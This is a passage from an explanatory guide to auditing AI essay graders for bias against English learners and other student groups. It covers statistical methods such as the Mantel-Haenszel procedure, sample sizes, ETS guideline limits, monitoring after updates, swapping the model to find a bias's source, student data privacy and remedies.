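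Rewording tests only the features the auditor thought to change. To find out how the grader treats real students, the auditor compares the grader's scores with human scores among students whose work is equally good.

One human score per essay is too imprecise for this, because noise in the human scores creates a false gap between groups of different average ability. More raters reduce the noise. If two raters' scores correlate at ρ, the reliability of the average of k raters is given by a standard formula, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies to longer tests:

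reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In the PERSUADE essays, two raters' scores correlated at 0.75. For groups half a point apart, the false gap is (1 − reliability) × 0.5, or about 0.13 points with one rater, 0.07 with two and 0.05 with three. With a single rater, an auditor looking for a gap of 0.1 could find one that doesn't exist.

The raters should score independently, without seeing the machine's score or the student's group, and the auditor should assign essays to them at random. ETS reports that when the kappa between human raters is below 0.60, models trained on their scores are nearly always too inaccurate to use. Raters who agree that poorly are also a weak standard for an audit, so it is better to improve the rubric and the raters' training first.

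### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Testing organizations use the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to check whether an exam question is harder for one group than for equally able people in another. They usually match people on their total test score. An auditor can instead match them on their average score from human graders, and count how many in each group the machine passes.

In this invented example, the pass mark is 4:

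| Human score | Native speakers, machine pass / fail | English learners, machine pass / fail | A × D / N | B × C / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 / 80 | 5 / 45 | 6.00 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 160 / 40 | 34 / 16 | 10.24 | 5.44 |
| 5 | 95 / 5 | 45 / 5 | 3.17 | 1.50 |
| Total | | | 19.41 | 9.61 |

In each row, A and B are the native speakers who pass and fail, C and D are the learners who pass and fail, and N is everyone in the row. The procedure divides one total by the other:

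odds ratio = sum of (A × D / N) / sum of (B × C / N) = 19.41 / 9.61 = 2.02

A ratio of 1 would mean that the machine treats equally good work alike. Here, native speakers have about twice the odds of passing as learners with the same human score.

Overall, the machine passes 69% of the native speakers and 56% of the learners. If it passed learners at the native speakers' rate in every row, 65% of them would pass. So about 9 points of the 13-point gap come from the machine, and the rest arises because human graders gave the learners' essays lower scores.

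The natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.70. *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* lists the three categories ETS uses for such results. Category C, moderate to large, requires a logarithm of at least 0.64 that is also more than two standard errors above 0.43. Category B, slight to moderate, requires a logarithm of at least 0.43 that is also more than two standard errors above zero. All other results are in category A, negligible. The standard error in the example is 0.27, so the result is large enough for C but not precise enough, which puts it in B. With five times as many students and the same percentages, it would be in C. ETS designed these categories for exam questions, so they are only a rough guide for auditing graders.

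The procedure can miss a bias that changes direction. If the machine is too harsh on learners' weak essays and too lenient on their strong ones, the pooled ratio may be close to 1, so the auditor should also look at each row. Reducing scores to pass or fail also discards information. *Evaluation of the Magnitude of Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items* (Thayer and Zwick, 1994) discusses an extension of the test that uses the whole scale.

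Biases on different questions can cancel out or add up over a whole exam, as the textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* points out, so the auditor should test the total as well as each question. Testing each question will also produce some false flags. With 40 questions and a 5% significance level, a fair grader would get two on average. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing company ACT, warns that when only about 5% of questions are flagged, many of the flags may be false.

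### How many students the comparison needs

Comparing two groups of students takes far more essays than comparing two versions of one essay, because the students differ in many other ways. If the gap between machine and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group, then

students needed in each group = 2 × 2.8² × 0.8² / effect²

| Smallest gap to detect, in points | Pairs for a counterfactual test | Students in each group |
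|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 282 | 1,004 |
| 0.2 | 71 | 251 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 40 |

(The smallest samples in the table need to be slightly larger in practice.)

With 30 students in each group, the smallest gap a comparison can reliably detect is about 0.58 points. Even if the measured gap is zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.40, so a school's report of "no significant difference" from a sample this size is weak evidence that there is no gap.

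Adding more students from the larger group helps only up to a point. A district with 200 English learners can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about 0.16 points, however many native speakers it includes. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* recommends oversampling small groups so that there are enough papers to analyse. A district that has already used every paper from a group can combine papers from several years or from other districts, provided the same grader scored them all.

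### Guideline limits

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, attribute the usual limits to a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. The ETS guideline adds the limits for groups:

| Measure | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Kappa or correlation between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Fall in kappa compared with two human raters | Less than 0.10 |
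| Standardized mean difference, everyone | Less than 0.15 |
| Standardized mean difference, each group | Less than 0.10 or 0.15 |

Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* uses the 0.15 limit for the state's engine.

ETS describes such limits as checkpoints that should not decide the matter alone. In one of its own cases, a test of short social studies answers, two questions had a standardized mean difference above 0.10 for a racial or ethnic group. Both would have passed a strict limit of 0.15, but ETS accepted only the one at 0.12, because the group was small and a review found no fairness problem. It dropped the other, at 0.145, from the reported scores because its wording was potentially troublesome, the group was large and the effect on those scores was substantial. That question also had poor statistics overall.

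Chance matters more in small groups. For 50 students, with the same spread of 0.8 and human scores with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.11. A perfectly fair grader would then exceed 0.10 in either direction more than a third of the time. ETS therefore advises looking at confidence intervals too.

A difference within the limit can still affect students. If the pass mark equals a group's average score, lowering the group's scores by 0.10 standard deviations cuts its pass rate from 50% to 46%.

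ETS also uses the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, which allows for noise in the human scores. An answer's true score is the average it would get from all possible trained raters, which statisticians can't observe but can allow for if some answers have two human scores. The measure is

1 − (average squared gap between machine score and true score) / (variance of true scores)

ETS treats 0.70 as a usual minimum and suggests that above 0.95 there is little opportunity for bias between groups, but a small group could still be graded with a large bias. At 0.95, the remaining error is 5% of the variance. If all of it were a constant deduction from a group making up a tenth of the students, that group would lose about 0.7 standard deviations.

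### Errors that vary more in one group

A grader can be right on average for a group but unreliable for its individual members. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) gives the example of an essay scorer that grades some non-native speakers accurately and others arbitrarily. If those students' errors average zero, the standardized mean difference would not detect the problem.

The auditor can detect this by comparing the spread of the errors as well as their average. *FairTree* tests both and searches for the groups where they change, including groups defined by a range of a continuous variable such as age. It could find, for example, that a grader becomes unreliable for students with less than two years of English. Debelak tested it on simulated data and census records, so its performance on essays is unknown.

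Some studies use a single measure, overall score accuracy, which *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes as the share of the variation in squared errors that group membership accounts for. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so the measure can't show whether the machine is too harsh or too lenient. Auditors need a companion measure, the overall score difference, to see that.

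The comparison also has to include work that the software rejects before scoring, which the Texas figures left out.

### Step 6: Examine the comments

The auditor can reuse the essays and cues from the counterfactual tests and keep the comments as well as the scores. Teachers who don't know which cue each comment came from then record whether the comment asks for evidence, questions the reasoning, corrects grammar or only praises. These categories are easier to interpret than a statistical distance between texts. If 50% of comments to one group and 40% to another ask for better evidence, an unpaired comparison needs about 385 comments per group to detect the difference reliably. Using the same essays for both groups usually reduces this number.

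An auditor who prefers to count words should choose the word list from one half of the comments and count those words in the other half, to avoid exaggerating the difference.

This step finds unequal teaching behind equal scores. It doesn't show whether the difference harms students.

### Step 7: Check decisions at the pass mark

Averages can look acceptable while many students get the wrong result. For each group, the auditor therefore calculates how often the machine fails students whom the human raters passed, and how often it passes students whom they failed.

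The rate of wrongful fails can be alarming even before auditors split it by group. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 4 out of 6 on one set of English essays and used one trained rater's scores as the reference. Without correction, the models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all the essays, compared with 4% for the other trained rater.

To tell a wrongful failure rate of 5% in one group from 10% in another, the auditor needs about 430 students in each group who deserve to pass. Essays close to the pass mark are the most informative, so it makes sense to give them extra human ratings.

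A gap in wrongful failures can come from measurement bias or from equal harshness toward everyone, so the gap alone doesn't prove measurement bias. The results of step 5 help to distinguish these causes. Both harm students, but they require different remedies.

### Step 8: Repeat the tests after every change

The school keeps an anchor set of essays with trusted human scores and has the grader rescore it whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes. A set of 20 to 100 essays is enough to detect most changes in how harshly the grader scores overall.

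Fifty essays from each group are not enough to show whether an update has widened the gap between groups by a small amount. If the change in each essay's score has a standard deviation of 0.6, the smallest change in the gap that the auditor can reliably detect with 50 essays per group is about 0.34 points. Detecting a change of 0.1 takes about 565 per group. It is cheaper to keep the cue pairs from step 3 and the reworded pairs from step 4 and rerun them, because they need no new human marking. A few hundred pairs can reveal a small penalty.

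The anchor essays should stay secret. If the supplier uses them to tune the grader, they will no longer show how it treats new work.

Texas reviewed four monitoring reports every day during its spring 2024 tests. They covered how many answers were sent to people for scoring and how closely the engine's scores matched theirs. The state's description doesn't mention a breakdown by student group. An exam body that already holds data on student groups could add one.

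### Swapping the model to find the source

When an audit finds a bias, the tester next checks whether it comes from the underlying model or the product around it. The tester first replaces the model, preferably with one from a different company, and keeps the prompt, rubric, examples, settings and essays the same. The tester then runs the original model with a prompt that contains only the official rubric.

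These are four possible results for an essay reworded in dialect, in points lost beyond what human graders took off (the numbers are invented):

| Product with model A | Same product with model B | Model A with a plain prompt | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 | Model A |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 | The product's prompt or examples |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Model A's response to this particular prompt |
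| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | A bias that both models share, or the rubric |

Only the first result is clear evidence of inherited bias. In the last case, the tester can change the rubric. If the loss remains under several rubrics, a bias shared by both models becomes the more likely explanation.

Oketch and colleagues show how to analyse this kind of comparison on real essays. Their statistical model estimates how the gap between human and machine scores varies with two factors, the grading model and the writer's group. The interaction between these factors is the important term because it shows whether the difference in that gap between groups depends on the grading model.

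A model that spreads its scores over half the range of another will tend to show half the penalty, so the tester should divide each model's penalty by the standard deviation of its scores. Comparing two models also takes more essays than the original test. If the models' errors are unrelated, detecting a difference of 0.1 between their penalties takes about 565 pairs, twice the usual number.

Swapping the model behind a prompted grader may take an engineer an afternoon. With a fine-tuned grader, the second model must first be trained on the same scored essays. In both cases the supplier usually has to do the work, because customers rarely control which model a product uses.

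### Protecting students' data

The tests with names, labels and reworded essays don't require records of real students' race or language, because the auditor supplies the cues. Comparisons of real groups do require them, but the district doesn't have to share them with the grader. It can send each essay under a random code, keep the list of codes and groups on its own system, and match the scores to the groups afterwards. It should also remove names and addresses from the essays.

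In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act generally requires consent before a school discloses identifiable student records. It makes exceptions for some contractors doing the school's own work and some studies done on the school's behalf. European data protection law allows organizations to process data on racial or ethnic origin only on specific grounds, and the AI Act adds a narrow ground for detecting bias in high-risk systems. A school and its data protection officer should agree on who may see the data and when to delete it. The school should avoid publishing results for groups so small that readers could identify a student.

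Some schools have no data on which group each student belongs to, and guessing it from a name is a poor substitute. If a fifth of the students in each guessed group belong to the other, a true gap of 0.10 points will measure as 0.06, and the auditor will need nearly three times as many students to detect it. Asking students to state their group voluntarily is more accurate, although those who answer may differ from those who don't.

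### What to do after a finding

The right response depends on which test found the problem.

If scores or comments change with a name or a label, the school should stop sending that information to the grader. This is the easiest remedy and can start the same day, but it does not remove a penalty for the way the student writes English.

If the grader is too harsh or too lenient with everyone, the school can recalibrate it using the anchor set. Recalibrating each group separately is a bad idea. For example, a grader might take half a point off essays by English learners whose sentences follow the grammar of their first language. If half of all learners write this way, the average loss is a quarter of a point. Adding a quarter of a point to every learner's score would leave half of them a quarter of a point too low and the other half a quarter of a point too high. It would also make the score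 depend on the student's group, which raises legal problems.

If the grader penalises particular wording, the supplier has to change the prompt, the model or the training data. Until then, the school can restrict the grader to uses that passed the audit. A grader that penalises dialect in essays may be acceptable for one-word answers, or for practice work that a teacher reads anyway. A restriction can be narrow, as when ETS dropped one question.

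For results that affect a student's future, the safest response to a serious bias is to return to human scoring until a new version passes the audit. The human scores from steps 4 and 5 show whether this would help. If teachers deduct as many marks for dialect as the machine does, the school also needs to retrain them.

If the school finds bias, it should also have people rescore earlier work from the affected group, beginning with students just below the pass mark. It should then test any remedy on new essays, because a prompt adjusted until it worked on one set may not work on another.

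### What teachers, districts and vendors can do

A teacher can remove names, leave out labels, start a new conversation for each essay, and mark a few essays before looking at the machine's scores. Changing one cue in ten essays can reveal only effects of about half a point or more, so finding no difference does not show that the grader is fair. A teacher who sees a large difference that persists over repeated runs has good reason to report it.

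A district or university can run all eight steps, and it has the most influence before it signs a contract. It can require advance notice of model changes, access to the full text of a request, a version that stays fixed during the school year, and results for each student group with sample sizes and confidence intervals. Small districts that use the same product can share one audit. An exam body should do all of this and have several trained raters score a random sample of work in every session.

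Unlike its customers, a vendor can run the model swap before release and publish the result, keep the old version available until customers have tested the new one, and retrain a fine-tuned grader on essays that have the same score in standard English and in dialect. ETS suggests that vendors that train their own scoring models also build a separate model for each group and compare them. If the models differ, the groups' writing may relate to the human scores in different ways, and a single model trained on everyone may fit the smaller group badly.
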